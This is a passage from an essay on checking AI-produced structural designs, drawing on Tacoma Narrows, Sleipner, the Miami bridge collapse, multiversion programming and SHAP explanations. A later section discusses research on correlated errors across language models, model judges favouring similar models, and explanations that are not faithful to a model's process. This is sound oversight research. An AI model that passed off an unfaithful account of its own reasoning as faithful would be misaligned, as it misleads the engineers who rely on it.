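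Tanswell and Berg (2025) argue that checking a language model's proof cannot supply a justification that the proof lacked, because such proofs are harder for people to check than human ones. This is a serious worry about the agent's log, but it is weaker where a small program does the checking, as with the Riemann proof, or where a certificate reduces the check to a little arithmetic.

None of this shows what an engineer would do better by knowing the reasons for a design. The reasons could plausibly help the engineer notice a missing requirement, know where the design stops working, predict the effect of a change, or find the cause of a failure.

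### A bridge that met its specification

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened on July 1, 1940, and collapsed on November 7. Its main span was 2,800 feet (853 m) long, but the girders that stiffened the deck were only 8 feet deep. The deck had rippled up and down in light winds since construction. On the morning it collapsed, in a wind of about 42 miles per hour, the deck began to twist from side to side, roughly once every five seconds, until it broke up.

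The federal engineers who investigated found that the bridge was strong enough for the static loads, including wind, that designers of the time usually considered. Wind pressure grows with the square of wind speed, so a static check for a 100 mph wind would apply nearly six times the pressure the bridge faced that morning.

A simplified equation for a twisting deck shows what such a check leaves out:

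Iθ″ + cθ′ + kθ = M

Here θ is the angle of twist, θ′ is how fast it changes and θ″ is how fast that rate changes. I is the deck's resistance to being set in motion, c is the damping that makes movement die away, k is the stiffness, and M is the twisting effect of the wind. A static check assumes the deck is still, so both rates are zero and the equation reduces to kθ = M. The engineer then only has to confirm that the twist and the stresses are small.

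Once the deck moves, it changes the flow of air around it. The wind's effect then includes a part, aθ′, that grows with the speed of twisting, where a depends on the wind speed and the shape of the deck. Moving it to the left gives

Iθ″ + (c − a)θ′ + kθ = M₀

where M₀ is the steady part of the wind's effect. If a is larger than c, the damping becomes negative and every swing is bigger than the last. The wind doesn't have to gust in time with the bridge. In a static check a is multiplied by zero, so engineers could have repeated that check any number of times, with perfect arithmetic, without finding the problem.

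The designers had a derivation, so this is a weaker argument for understanding a design than it looks. Leon Moisseiff, who chose the shallow girders, was a leading expert on the theory behind them. In that theory, the weight hanging from the cables helps them keep their shape under traffic, so the deck needs less stiffness. Moisseiff had also helped extend the theory to sideways wind. The designers could have explained every step, and the explanation helped persuade people that such a slender deck was safe.

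A derivation provides a list of assumptions that someone can question. A reader of the Tacoma calculations could have seen that they treated the wind as a steady push and asked what would happen if the deck moved. If a network outputs only the depth of a girder, the reader has no stated assumption to question. But someone still has to ask, and for Tacoma, the history of earlier bridges was more likely to prompt the question than the calculations were. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the 19th century, and witnesses had described decks that heaved and twisted, but engineers considered those bridges too short and light to be relevant.

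A different kind of check could have revealed the danger. Frederick Farquharson was already testing models of the bridge at the University of Washington because the real one moved so much. A model that is free to move in a wind tunnel can twist even if nobody knows about aerodynamic instability. Likewise, a test load could make a real stairwell beam twist even if nobody had thought about restraint. Realistic tests can therefore expose a missing requirement without a derivation, if they include whatever the specification left out. Simulations are less likely to do so because they contain only the physics that someone chose to put in.

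### A circuit that worked at the right temperature

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex produced a working circuit without a derivation. The circuit, described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997), had to tell apart tones of 1 kHz and 10 kHz by outputting 0 volts for one and 5 volts for the other. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the cells on a chip that users can rewire by sending it data. The circuit was set by 1,800 bits and had no clock or outside components for measuring time. Each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat, and many people thought the task impossible.

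A program started with 50 random settings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone, and gave it a score based on

|average output at 1 kHz − average output at 10 kHz|

The program carried the best circuit into the next generation and bred the other 49 from the higher-scoring circuits, with random changes. It repeated this 5,000 times over two to three weeks. By about generation 4,100, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

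Thompson froze cells at constant values to find out which ones affected performance. Only 32 of the 100 had to stay active. Some of those had no path of connections to the output, but the circuit performed worse when they were frozen. Thompson suggested that they might act on their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Neither simulations of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced its behaviour.

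The circuit also had limits that its score did not measure. During evolution, the chip was at about 31 °C, give or take 5 degrees, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the high tone sometimes dropped to zero. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the low tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts.

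Thompson could explain this in outline. The circuit had no clock, so it had to keep time by the natural behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature. An engineer would know from this to worry about temperature, but would need the measurements to know how much variation is safe. For the floor beam, the formula for sag shows that the span matters a great deal and the paint colour doesn't, and it also gives the amount of sag at any span for which its assumptions hold.

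Without an explanation, an engineer can still map a design's limits by testing, but has to guess what to vary. Ten conditions with five settings each make nearly 10 million combinations, and testing them all at five seconds each would take about a year and a half. Thompson proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips at once, taken from different batches and held at different temperatures and voltages. This would probably produce a sturdier circuit, but Thompson accepted that it could not cover every combination.

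Behaviour over long periods is even harder to test. Each of Thompson's evaluations lasted five seconds, and some circuits run normally for a long time before their behaviour changes. Researchers who later probed the circuit never fully explained how it measured time, but they found that the whole circuit returns to a fixed state whenever the input signal goes high, so problems are very unlikely to build up slowly. This partial explanation gave more assurance than any practical number of five-second tests could.

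### Changing the design

Thompson also loaded the final population of circuits into a different region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and after 100 more generations performance was perfect again. The 1997 paper does not include a test on a second chip. When researchers later tried one of nominally the same type, the circuit performed worse.

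Nobody could have predicted that 7% from the circuit diagram. With the floor beam, an engineer can predict the effect of most changes immediately. If the span grows from 7 m to 7.5 m, the moment grows by a factor of (7.5/7)², an increase of about 15%. The beam had 2% to spare, so it now fails.

But predicting the effect of a change may not matter much if the engineer can check it quickly. An engineer who cannot explain a pixelated radio structure can still change it, rerun the solver and see whether it passes. Checking replaces understanding quite well here, as long as the engineer rechecks the design after every change.

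People make many changes without consulting an engineer. A builder cuts a hole in a beam for a pipe, or a colleague tidies up a drawing, and neither thinks the change needs an engineer. Familiar designs offer some protection, because most people on a building site know not to cut through the flange of a steel beam. With Thompson's circuit, by contrast, a sensible engineer would probably delete the unconnected cells as clutter.

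Checks can also miss small losses that add up. Thompson's program froze cells one at a time, and freezing some of those in the top-left corner had an effect too small for the test to detect. Once the program had frozen them all, the loss was quite noticeable. Each change had passed a comparison with the previous version. A better procedure would compare every new version with the original and limit the total loss from all the changes.

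### Finding the cause of a failure

After a collapse, investigators want to know what physically happened, and they can often find out without the derivation. At Tacoma they had the wreckage, film of the bridge and Farquharson's models. They could have investigated similarly if an AI system had chosen the girders, because the air and steel would have behaved the same.

They also want to know why the designers allowed it to happen, since other structures may share the mistake. Designers commonly treated wind as a static load, so engineers knew to look at other bridges with shallow girders. In 1946, engineers added stiffening trusses to the Bronx–Whitestone Bridge in New York, which had opened in 1939 and also moved in the wind.

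If a stairwell beam in the agent's office building failed, the log would contain the agent's assumption about the slab, and the firm could search its other projects for the same assumption. If a network had chosen the beams and left no such record, the firm might have to recheck every building on which it had used the network. It could still find the dangerous beams, because once the investigators knew that restraint was the problem, they could add a check for it. The record would mainly save time, which matters when people are still using the other buildings.

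Here a complete log may be more useful than an engineer's understanding, because an engineer who fully understood the design two years ago may have forgotten step 12 or left the firm.

### Building from rules nobody could derive

Engineers have built safely for centuries without modern derivations. Medieval masons had no theory of stress, but they used rules of proportion, such as making a pier a certain fraction of the span. Heyman, the engineer who described the London steel offices, has argued that such rules suit masonry well. The stresses in old stone buildings are usually far below what would crush the stone, so safety depends on whether the shape is stable. If a mason doubles every dimension of a stable arch, all the weights grow by the same factor, and the forces follow the same path through the stone.

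The same rule would fail for beams. If an engineer doubles every dimension of a beam that carries only its own weight, the weight increases by a factor of 8 and the bending moment by a factor of 16, because the span has doubled as well. The section modulus increases only by a factor of 8, so the stress doubles. If a builder used proportions learned from small beams for a large one, it could break. The rules worked for familiar materials, shapes and sizes, but builders could not tell from them where they would stop working.

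Tests let engineers build an unfamiliar form without deriving its strength, but they had to pay for a new series of tests each time. The Britannia Bridge in Wales, which opened in 1850, carried trains through enormous iron tubes. When it was designed, nobody had a theory of how thin iron plates buckle. William Fairbairn loaded model tubes until they failed, found that the top tended to buckle first, and strengthened it. His team worked up to a one-sixth scale model.

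Modern codes still contain results of this kind. To design a steel column in Europe, an engineer looks up a buckling curve for the type of section. Theory gives the curve's general form, but researchers adjusted the curve to fit more than a thousand tests on real columns, which are never perfectly straight or free of internal stress. An engineer who signs for a column therefore relies partly on numbers that nobody derived from first principles. In Durán and Formanek's terms, those numbers rest on validation and a long history of success.

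A record like that covers only structures similar to the ones in it, and new designs can become less similar gradually. The Golden Gate Bridge, opened in 1937, has stiffening trusses about 1/168 as deep as its main span is long. The ratio was 1/209 for the Bronx–Whitestone Bridge and 1/350 for Tacoma Narrows, which was also unusually narrow. Each looked like another step in a series of successful designs. Without a theory of how decks behave in moving air, engineers could not tell that Tacoma Narrows was different in kind.

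Inverse design makes this problem more common, because every search may produce an unfamiliar shape. Engineers can still build a track record for the method, as researchers have begun to do with the few Princeton chips they made and measured. But an engineer who receives an algorithm-shaped steel joint will find no buckling curve for it in the design code. If the solver's model might have left something out, the engineer can have several joints made and load them until they break.

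## When does an independent calculation catch an error, and when does it repeat it?

Loading a joint until it breaks is expensive, and nobody does it to a whole building, so engineers usually check a calculation by doing another one. NCEES wants independent checks of AI outputs but doesn't define "independent". The definition matters because a second calculation can catch an error in the first only if it can give a different result.

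### From rereading to a second firm

Suppose the designer of the 7 m floor beam correctly works out a load of 9.225 kN/m², but forgets to multiply it by the 3 m width of floor the beam supports and enters 9.225 kN per metre of beam. The calculated bending moment falls from 169.5 to 56.5 kNm, and an IPE 200 passes the bending check.

The easiest check is to reread the sheet. A reader who sees the same 9.225 on two consecutive lines and finds the arithmetic that follows correct may well approve the beam.

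A rough estimate takes less time and works better here. Steel floor beams are often about a twentieth to a twenty-fifth as deep as their span. That suggests 280 to 350 mm for this one, so 200 mm looks wrong immediately. The rule works because it comes from other floors and uses nothing on the designer's sheet, but it is too coarse to reveal a 10% mistake.

A second program run on the designer's input will choose the IPE 200 again. A colleague who starts from the drawings has to measure the strip and will probably find the error. But colleagues in one office may share a spreadsheet with an old mistake in it, or have learned the same bad habit from the same person. A separate firm with its own model avoids most of these shared errors, but it will still accept a floor load of 3.0 kN/m² from the client's brief, even if the tenant plans to fill the office with filing cabinets.

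A more expensive check therefore helps only if it shares less with the original calculation. Anything the two calculations share can introduce a common-cause error, a single mistake that makes both wrong.

### Bridge checks in Britain and checking engineers in Germany

Britain has a formal version of this ladder for road bridges. Several steel box-girder bridges failed during construction around 1970, including those at Milford Haven in Wales and West Gate in Melbourne. Design and check certificates followed in the 1970s, according to Designing Buildings' *Design and Check Certificates*. Under the Design Manual for Roads and Bridges (2002), an approval authority reviews the proposals, a checker independently checks the design, and both the designer and the checker certify the result. The manual's current standard, *Technical approval of highway structures*, sorts structures into categories.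 For a simple structure, the checker can be another engineer in the same organisation, but Category 3, which covers major or unusual structures, requires a checker from a separate organisation.

*Design Check Liability* describes a Category 3 check as one in which a second firm uses its own model and method of analysis but the same design criteria as the designer. Sharing the criteria is sensible, since two firms that assumed different traffic loads would get different answers and learn little from the difference. But if a criterion is wrong, both calculations will contain the error. The approval authority is the main protection against that, because it reviews the proposals themselves.

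In Germany, a *Prüfingenieur*, or checking engineer, reviews the structural calculations for many buildings, which Germans call the four-eyes principle. Hennecke (2021), in *Vier-Augen-Prinzip erhöht die Sicherheit am Bau*, argues that it makes construction safer, but is hardly neutral as a vice-president of the checking engineers' federation.

In Bavaria, checking engineers act on behalf of the building authority and a state ministry supervises them, according to Gesetze Bayern's *PrüfVBau*. Checking experts work for the client but don't have to follow the client's instructions. Under the same rules, anyone with a production, trade or supply interest connected to the work is not independent. Candidates must also have shown above-average ability as engineers.

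The British description focuses mostly on separating the calculations, while the Bavarian rules focus mostly on separating the people. Two structures failed after formal reviews, which suggests that engineers need both kinds of separation.

### The platform that sank

Norwegian Contractors built offshore platforms on hollow concrete bases that floated during construction. In August 1991 the company was lowering its twelfth, the base of Statoil's Sleipner A gas platform, into a fjord near Stavanger to prepare for floating the deck over it. The base was 110 m high and had 24 large cells, four of which continued upwards as shafts. The cells had 32 small triangular spaces between them, called tricells, which were open at the top and filled with seawater. A wall between a tricell and an empty shaft therefore had the full pressure of the sea on one side and none on the other.

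On August 23, one of these walls gave way when the base was about 5 m short of the planned depth. The pumps couldn't keep up with the water, and the base sank within 18 minutes. All 22 people on board got off. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total loss at about $700 million.

The wall behaved like a floor beam turned on its side, with water pushing on it instead of furniture. Near its ends the danger was shear, the tendency of one slice of the wall to slide past the next. Each end has to hold back half of the water's push, so the shear there is

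V = pL/2

where p is the pressure and L is the distance between the ends. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016) uses a simplified wall that is 5 m long between its corners and 0.55 m thick. The real wall needed to resist 70 m of water safely. Seawater at that depth presses with about 700 kN/m², which gives

V = 700 × 5 / 2 = 1,750 kN

for every metre of the wall's height. The stiffness of the concrete doesn't come into it, so an engineer needs only symmetry and a pencil.

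The designers instead took the shear from a finite element model of the whole base. The model had 23,000 elements, and its shear forces in the area that failed were 47% too low, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991). NAFEMS puts the shortfall at about 45%, and Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, at about 43%. For the simplified wall, a 47% shortfall would reduce the shear from 1,750 kN to about 930 kN.

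A coarse mesh can produce this kind of error even when the program works as intended. Shear rises in a straight line from zero in the middle of the wall to a peak at each end. The simplest elements each give a single average value, which applies at the element's centre. With four equal elements along the wall, the centre of the last one is an eighth of the wall's length from the end, where the shear is only three quarters of its peak. An engineer who treats that value as the worst case has already underestimated the peak shear by 25%.

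Distorted elements make the error worse. When NAFEMS tested a mesh with elements skewed like those in the Sleipner model, the shear was about 48% wrong at the element's centre, and 62% wrong if an engineer used that value for the end of the wall. Finer meshes are more accurate, but the computers available could not handle a fine mesh of the entire base. Engineers usually solve this by making a separate, finer model of the critical parts, which requires knowing which parts are critical.

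The wall was also too weak. Stirrups are small steel bars that run through a wall from one face towards the other and hold it together when shear would otherwise split it. In this wall, they stopped just below where it failed. A steel bar about a metre long, with a plate welded to each end, crossed the corner of the tricell, but the crack went around its ends. Collins and colleagues calculated that the tricell could have resisted another 20 m or so of water if the stirrups had continued upwards or the bar had been half a metre longer.

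Their model of the wall as built failed at 62 m of water, and the real wall had failed at about 65 m. According to Industriminne Draugen's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), Norwegian Contractors also paid for full-scale tests of eight sections, which confirmed the cause.

### Why the checks on Sleipner missed it

The project's software compared the forces with the strength at several thousand places under several hundred combinations of loads, and selected the critical places for engineers to check by hand. Because it underestimated the shear and overestimated the strength, it never selected the ends of the tricell walls. The hand checks used a different method, but engineers applied it at places selected by the calculation they were supposed to test.

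An outside firm, Veritec, also reviewed parts of the design, though Statoil chose which documents it saw. Wackers reports that Veritec raised concerns about long, narrow elements, and that two consultants then went through the irregular elements in the model. They proposed changes to some, but the ones in the tricells stayed. Those were skewed by 13 and 26 degrees, and according to the team's handbook, results were generally good up to 45 degrees. One of the consultants had also found similar elements in the approved design of an earlier platform, Gullfaks C, but those were in the domes on top of the cells, so they were weak evidence about a tricell wall.

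NAFEMS concludes that hand calculation would have been sufficient. It would clearly have been sufficient to find the force, but it might not have prevented the wall from failing. The design code's formula for shear strength overestimated how much compression along the wall strengthens it, and Collins and colleagues report that the formula predicted failure at 120 m of water. The wall needed to withstand only 105 m, which is 70 m multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5. An engineer who had the correct shear force and trusted the formula could still have approved the wall. Statoil's investigators also concluded that correct forces alone would not have led to a correct design, because the joint needed its own analysis.

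A cruder check might have worked better than the formula. A force of 1,750 kN spread over a thickness of 0.55 m gives a stress of 3.2 N/mm², several times what designers usually allow in concrete without stirrups or helpful compression. A hand result nearly twice the computer's would also have given the team a reason to distrust the mesh everywhere else.

Wackers, who studies technology and society, rejects the usual account of a "fundamental error" and argues that the designers made reasonable choices, each of which passed the reviews of the time. Investigators could call them errors only because the platform had sunk. This argument explains well why successive reviewers accepted the elements, since they all had much the same idea of what was normal. It is less convincing as a defence of the shear forces, because V = pL/2 already held before the accident.

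Engineers designed the replacement using the hand calculation methods they had used on the first such platforms 20 years earlier. By the time new computer results arrived, they had designed the whole base and contractors had built most of it. The base received its deck in April 1993.

### The review that left out the joints

Unlike with Sleipner, a separate firm checked the Florida bridge's design, using its own model and a different program. FIGG Bridge Engineers designed the bridge to carry students of Florida International University over an eight-lane road in Miami. Its main span was a 174-foot concrete truss with a single row of diagonals down the middle, so if one joint failed, nothing else could carry the load. Contractors set the span in place on March 10, 2018. Five days later it fell on the traffic below, killing six people.

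The joint that failed was at the north end, where a diagonal met the deck. Because the diagonal leaned at about 32 degrees, it pushed outwards about 1.6 times as hard as it pushed down. The outward push tried to slide it off the deck. Friction from the downward push resisted this, and so did the steel bars that crossed the joint. With the values in FIGG's calculations, the code's formula for the resistance comes to

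0.9 × (60 × steel area + downward push)

in kips, with the area in square inches.

FIGG designed the joint for an outward push of less than 1,000 kips. After the collapse, four engineers at the Federal Highway Administration each modelled the bridge in a different program and got between 1,806 and 1,846 kips. The federal accident investigators, the NTSB, give these figures in *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019). If the outward push is 1,835 kips, the downward push is about 1,150. To resist the outward push, the steel has to supply about 890 kips, which takes about 15 square inches of steel. The drawings showed 4.8. The NTSB relied on less friction in its calculation and estimated that the joint needed about 13 square inches more, or nearly 18 in all.

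Florida's transport department required an independent review of unusual bridges, "using different programs and independent processes". FIGG first planned to have another of its offices do the review. The department insisted on an outside firm, so FIGG hired Louis Berger, which used a program FIGG had not used. But Louis Berger modelled only the finished bridge, and calculated the forces in the members but not in the joints. The bridge failed at a joint while it was still under construction. The review could have missed the problem even if all its calculations were correct.

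Money and time help explain the gap. Louis Berger asked for $110,000 and ten weeks. FIGG had a bid of $63,000 from another firm, and Louis Berger agreed to $61,000 and seven weeks for the same stated scope of work. Its engineer told investigators about having suggested an analysis of the joints, but the agreed budget and time were too small for it. The firm still certified that the plans met the requirements. It also lacked the state's qualification for complex concrete bridges, though a state website mistakenly listed it as qualified.

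The Bavarian arrangement would have kept the designer from negotiating the checker's fee, but it would not have helped if the authority had also bought a review that left out the joints. The NTSB blamed the collapse on FIGG's calculation errors and listed the inadequate review as a contributing cause. It recommended that Florida require reviewers to check the forces at every joint.

FIGG's own calculations also contained a warning. One of its four models put the outward push at the failed joint at about 2,000 kips, twice the results from two others, but the design used the lower results. The NTSB could not determine why. The discrepancy made no difference because nobody acted on it.

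To avoid this, engineers can decide before comparing two results how large a difference they will accept without an explanation. It is better to base that limit on whether the difference could change a pass into a fail than on a simple percentage. The four government models agreed within about 2% at the joint that failed, but at a lightly loaded joint elsewhere they ranged from 12 to 61 kips, a fivefold difference in a force too small to matter.

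### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose that two calculations are each wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or 0.25% of cases. Now suppose that 40% of the errors come from something the two share, such as a wrong load or a misread clause. Those errors affect 2% of cases and always hit both calculations. The remaining errors affect 3% of cases for each calculation and coincide only by chance. Both are then wrong in about

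0.02 + 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0209

or 2.1% of cases, more than eight times as many.

| Share of errors with a common cause | Both wrong, per 10,000 designs | First calculation's errors that the second avoids |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 95% |
| 10% | 70 | 86% |
| 40% | 209 | 58% |
| All | 500 | 0% |

Taking more care with the second calculation barely helps. At a 40% share, double errors would fall only from 209 to 200 even if the checker made no mistakes of their own, because the shared errors would remain. Adding a third calculation with the same shared cause would also leave about 200. Cutting the share from 40% to 10% removes two thirds of the double errors, even if no one becomes more accurate.

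These figures count every case in which both calculations are wrong, including some that are easy to spot. Two unrelated mistakes will rarely produce the same number, so an engineer who compares the results will usually notice a problem. But if both calculations use the same wrong load, they can agree to the last digit. The errors that go unnoticed after a comparison are therefore mostly shared ones, and close agreement is weak evidence that there are none.

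### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers usually can't measure how many errors have a common cause, because few projects pay for more than two versions. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students write 27 versions of a program. Their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested an idea then popular for aircraft and nuclear plants. Separate teams would write several programs from one specification, the programs would run side by side, and the majority answer would be used. The claimed benefit depended on the programs failing independently.

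Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same written requirements and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of an earlier program for the same problem.

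Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was correct on about 99% of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have been expected to fail together on about 126 of the million inputs. They failed together on 1,255, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

Different students went wrong in the same places without copying each other, because some parts of the problem were harder than others. For example, several mishandled the angle formed by three points on a straight line. Critics objected that students are not professionals and that industrial testing would have removed many of the faults. Both points may affect how often the programs failed, but neither gives much reason to expect the remaining failures to be independent.

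A second or third version was still well worth having. By the paper's counts, an average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a majority vote among three programs chosen at random would have failed on about 37. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. Multiplying the programs' failure probabilities would therefore have given a far too optimistic estimate.

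### Using one AI model to check another

Language models resemble the students in some ways. Different companies build them, but they learn from much of the same public text, including the same textbooks and worked examples. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

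Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel, Joschka Strüber and colleagues found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They measured how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce, and mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. They also found that models used as judges tend to give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

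Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and neither tested structural design, so an engineer can't use their figures to estimate how often two current models would misjudge the same beam. Still, the trend gives reason to doubt that better models will also be more independent checkers. A better model makes fewer errors, but a larger share of those that remain may be ones its checker would also make.

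The stairwell beams are a plausible example. Textbooks usually show a floor beam under a continuous slab because that is the common case. If one agent assumes that the slab holds every beam in place, a second model that reads the agent's input file may not flag the assumption. Running the same model twice is an even weaker check. It can reveal a chance error in one run, but both runs use the same weights and so share the same learned tendencies.

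A second model is still worth running because it costs little and may catch a dropped load or a wrong unit, but it would be a mistake to count it as the independent check. A firm could use its own records to estimate how often the two models make the same errors. Suppose it collects 50 errors that people have found in its design agent's work and gives the same tasks, without the agent's answers, to the checking model. If that model repeats 20 of the errors, about 40% are shared. With only 50 cases, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 26% to 54%, but a rough estimate is still better than assuming that the models share no errors.

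A test of the checker should use errors the agent really made. An engineer who plants mistakes will probably choose ones that look wrong to a person, and a model may be good at finding those while missing the ones it would make itself.

### Separating a check from the AI system's work

For the ten-storey office, the checker should start from the architect's drawings, the client's brief and the ground survey, and should not open the agent's input file until they have their own results.

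The checker first works out the load on each floor from the use of each room, including any plant or storage. The agent may have taken one figure for the whole building from the first page of the brief. If that figure is too low for a floor, a checker who copies it will repeat the error.

The checker must decide independently what supports each beam, what stops it twisting, and how the joints behave. The checker's model must also include the places where the structure could fail and the times when it could do so. A list of these, agreed before the work started, would have shown that the Florida review left out the joints and the construction stages. Neither the agent nor software that uses its results should write the list, because that is how the tricell walls on Sleipner came not to be checked by hand.

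Separate software is of limited value because established solvers rarely get the arithmetic wrong, but using it takes little effort and can expose a bug or a default setting that no one noticed in the first program. If the checker also uses an AI system to build the model, a person should settle the assumptions first. Otherwise, AI may build the same assumptions into both models.

The reading of the specification is the hardest part of a check to keep independent. An agent usually turns the brief into a short list of requirements early on, and everyone then works from the list because it is easier to read. If the list omits a requirement, the design, the tests and the review can all miss it, most obviously when the same agent writes both the design and the tests. The checker should therefore read the original brief and the relevant parts of the code, write their own list, and only then compare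 it with the agent's.

Even two firms that do all of this will normally use the same design code, and the Sleipner formula shows that a code can be wrong for an unusual structure. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (Ivar, 1997) called for more emphasis on basic structural mechanics in teaching and for automatic warnings in software. An engineer who understands the mechanics can at least ask whether a formula fits the structure. If doubt remains, the engineer needs a different theory or a physical test, because another calculation with the same formula will give the same answer.

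Few clients will pay for a complete second model of an ordinary office, but the most useful part of an independent check may not need one. A checker who has never seen the agent's file could mark on a printed floor plan what holds each beam in place, and would find nothing to mark on one side of a beam beside the stairwell.

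## Do explanations of an AI model show how it reached its answer?

A checker can mark up a floor plan without knowing how the agent designed the frame, but the signing engineer may still want to know. Many AI tools provide explanations. For a surrogate model, this is usually a set of numbers showing how much each input contributed to a prediction, and for a language model, it is usually text that the model writes about its own work. An explanation is *faithful* if it describes the process that produced the answer. Many explanations are not faithful, and an engineer usually can't tell by reading them.

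### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Take the IPE 400 beam that spans 8 m and sags by 5wL⁴/384EI, or 9.9 mm. If the client raises the load by 20% and the architect lengthens the span by 10%, the sag grows by a factor of

1.2 × 1.1⁴ = 1.757

which is an increase of 75.7%. The load's share of that increase depends on which change comes first. On the original beam, the extra load adds 20 percentage points. On the longer beam, the same extra load adds 29.3.

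The game theorist Lloyd Shapley dealt with problems of this kind by trying every order and taking the average:

| Order | Points due to load | Points due to span |
|---|---|---|
| Load changes first | 20.0 | 55.7 |
| Span changes first | 29.3 | 46.4 |
| Average | 24.6 | 51.1 |

The average therefore attributes about a third of the increase to the load and about two thirds to the span. Of the 75.7 points, 9.3 arise only because both inputs changed. The average splits those 9.3 points equally between the inputs, so the final figures don't show that the inputs interact.

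A popular method called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) assigns each input a share of a trained model's prediction. According to *Additive-feature-attribution methods* (2024), a review of SHAP's use in fluid dynamics and heat transfer, the method gives the only solution with three properties: the shares and a baseline add up to the model's prediction, a missing input gets no share, and an input's share doesn't fall if the model changes to rely on it more.

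Two inputs have two possible orders, but ten have about 3.6 million. Considering combinations instead of orders reduces the work, but 30 inputs would still require about a billion predictions, so the software usually estimates the shares.

*Interpretable machine learning for predicting splitting strength of asphalt concrete* (2026) is a typical engineering example. It explains the model's prediction as a baseline strength plus or minus a contribution from each input.

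These shares can show an engineer what a prediction depends on. If the drawing number had a large share in a prediction of beam sag, something would be wrong with the model's training data. If sideways restraint had no share in a prediction of beam strength, the engineer would have reason to suspect that the model ignored restraint. But if nobody had made restraint an input, there would be no share for it to check.

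The shares that SHAP assigns to each input don't show whether the prediction is right. The surrogate trained on spans up to 8 m predicted a sag of 29.6 mm at 12 m. With the 8 m beam as the baseline, SHAP would attribute the whole increase of 19.8 mm to the span. That explanation is faithful to the surrogate, but a real 12 m beam would sag 40 mm more than the 8 m beam.

Nor do they show which law the model has learned. Suppose a network had learned this rule instead of the real one:

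% increase in sag = 1.23 × % increase in load + 5.11 × % increase in span

For a 20% heavier load and a 10% longer span, it gives the same prediction and the same two shares as the real formula. If both changes are twice as large, it predicts a 151% increase, but the true figure is 190%.

### Testing whether the shares are faithful

To test an explanation, researchers need a case where they already know what the model depends on. *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* (2025) added an artificial input with a known effect to a forecasting problem. The SHAP values followed that effect closely (correlation 0.961). The paper warns against assuming the same accuracy for the original inputs, partly because nobody has a reliable way to attribute interactions between inputs.

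SHAP did much worse in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026). On average, 47% of the inputs it marked as relevant had only zero-weight connections to the network's hidden layer, so they couldn't have affected the answer. An input that has no effect should have an exact Shapley value of zero if each input varies independently. The fault may therefore lie in the software's estimates, but engineers normally get those estimates rather than exact values.

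In a third test, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) altered patterns of activity inside a language model and compared the effects with the patterns' SHAP scores. The scores had a correlation of only about 0.26 to 0.28 with how much each pattern mattered, and no significant relationship with whether its effect was positive or negative.

The most useful test for engineers uses a physical system with known equations. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network to imitate the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that meteorologists use as a simple example of chaos. The network accounted for 99.99% of the variation in its test data. The team then calculated from the equations alone what a correct explanation should look like.

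They found that the network's explanations could differ most from the physics where its forecasts were best. This is possible because many explanation methods depend on how fast a prediction changes as the inputs change, and a model can get a value right but its slope wrong. Suppose a surrogate's predicted sag oscillates by 0.1 mm either side of the true value, completing one cycle every 0.2 m of span. At a span of 8 m, the prediction is accurate to about 1%, but its slope can be wrong by 3.1 mm per metre, when the true slope is 4.9 mm per metre. An accurate surrogate can therefore mislead an engineer who asks how a slightly longer span would change the sag.

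### When two explanations disagree

Engineers can choose between several explanation methods, which can disagree about the same model. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compares three of them on a model that predicts diabetes. SHAP averages each input's contribution over combinations of inputs. LIME makes small changes to one case and fits a simple straight-line model to the results. Permutation importance shuffles one input across the whole test set and measures how much accuracy drops. The highest correlation between any two methods' rankings of the inputs was 0.11, which is almost no agreement.

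The explanation methods agreed much better in *A multi-method explainable AI for analyzing hybrid SARIMAX-GRU temperature forecasting*, a study of data-centre temperatures. SHAP, permutation importance and a method called integrated gradients had correlations of 0.88 to 1.00 with each other, but LIME's correlations with them were between 0.44 and 0.71. Of the practitioners interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% had encountered such disagreement in their work. The study found no principled method among those they used to resolve it.

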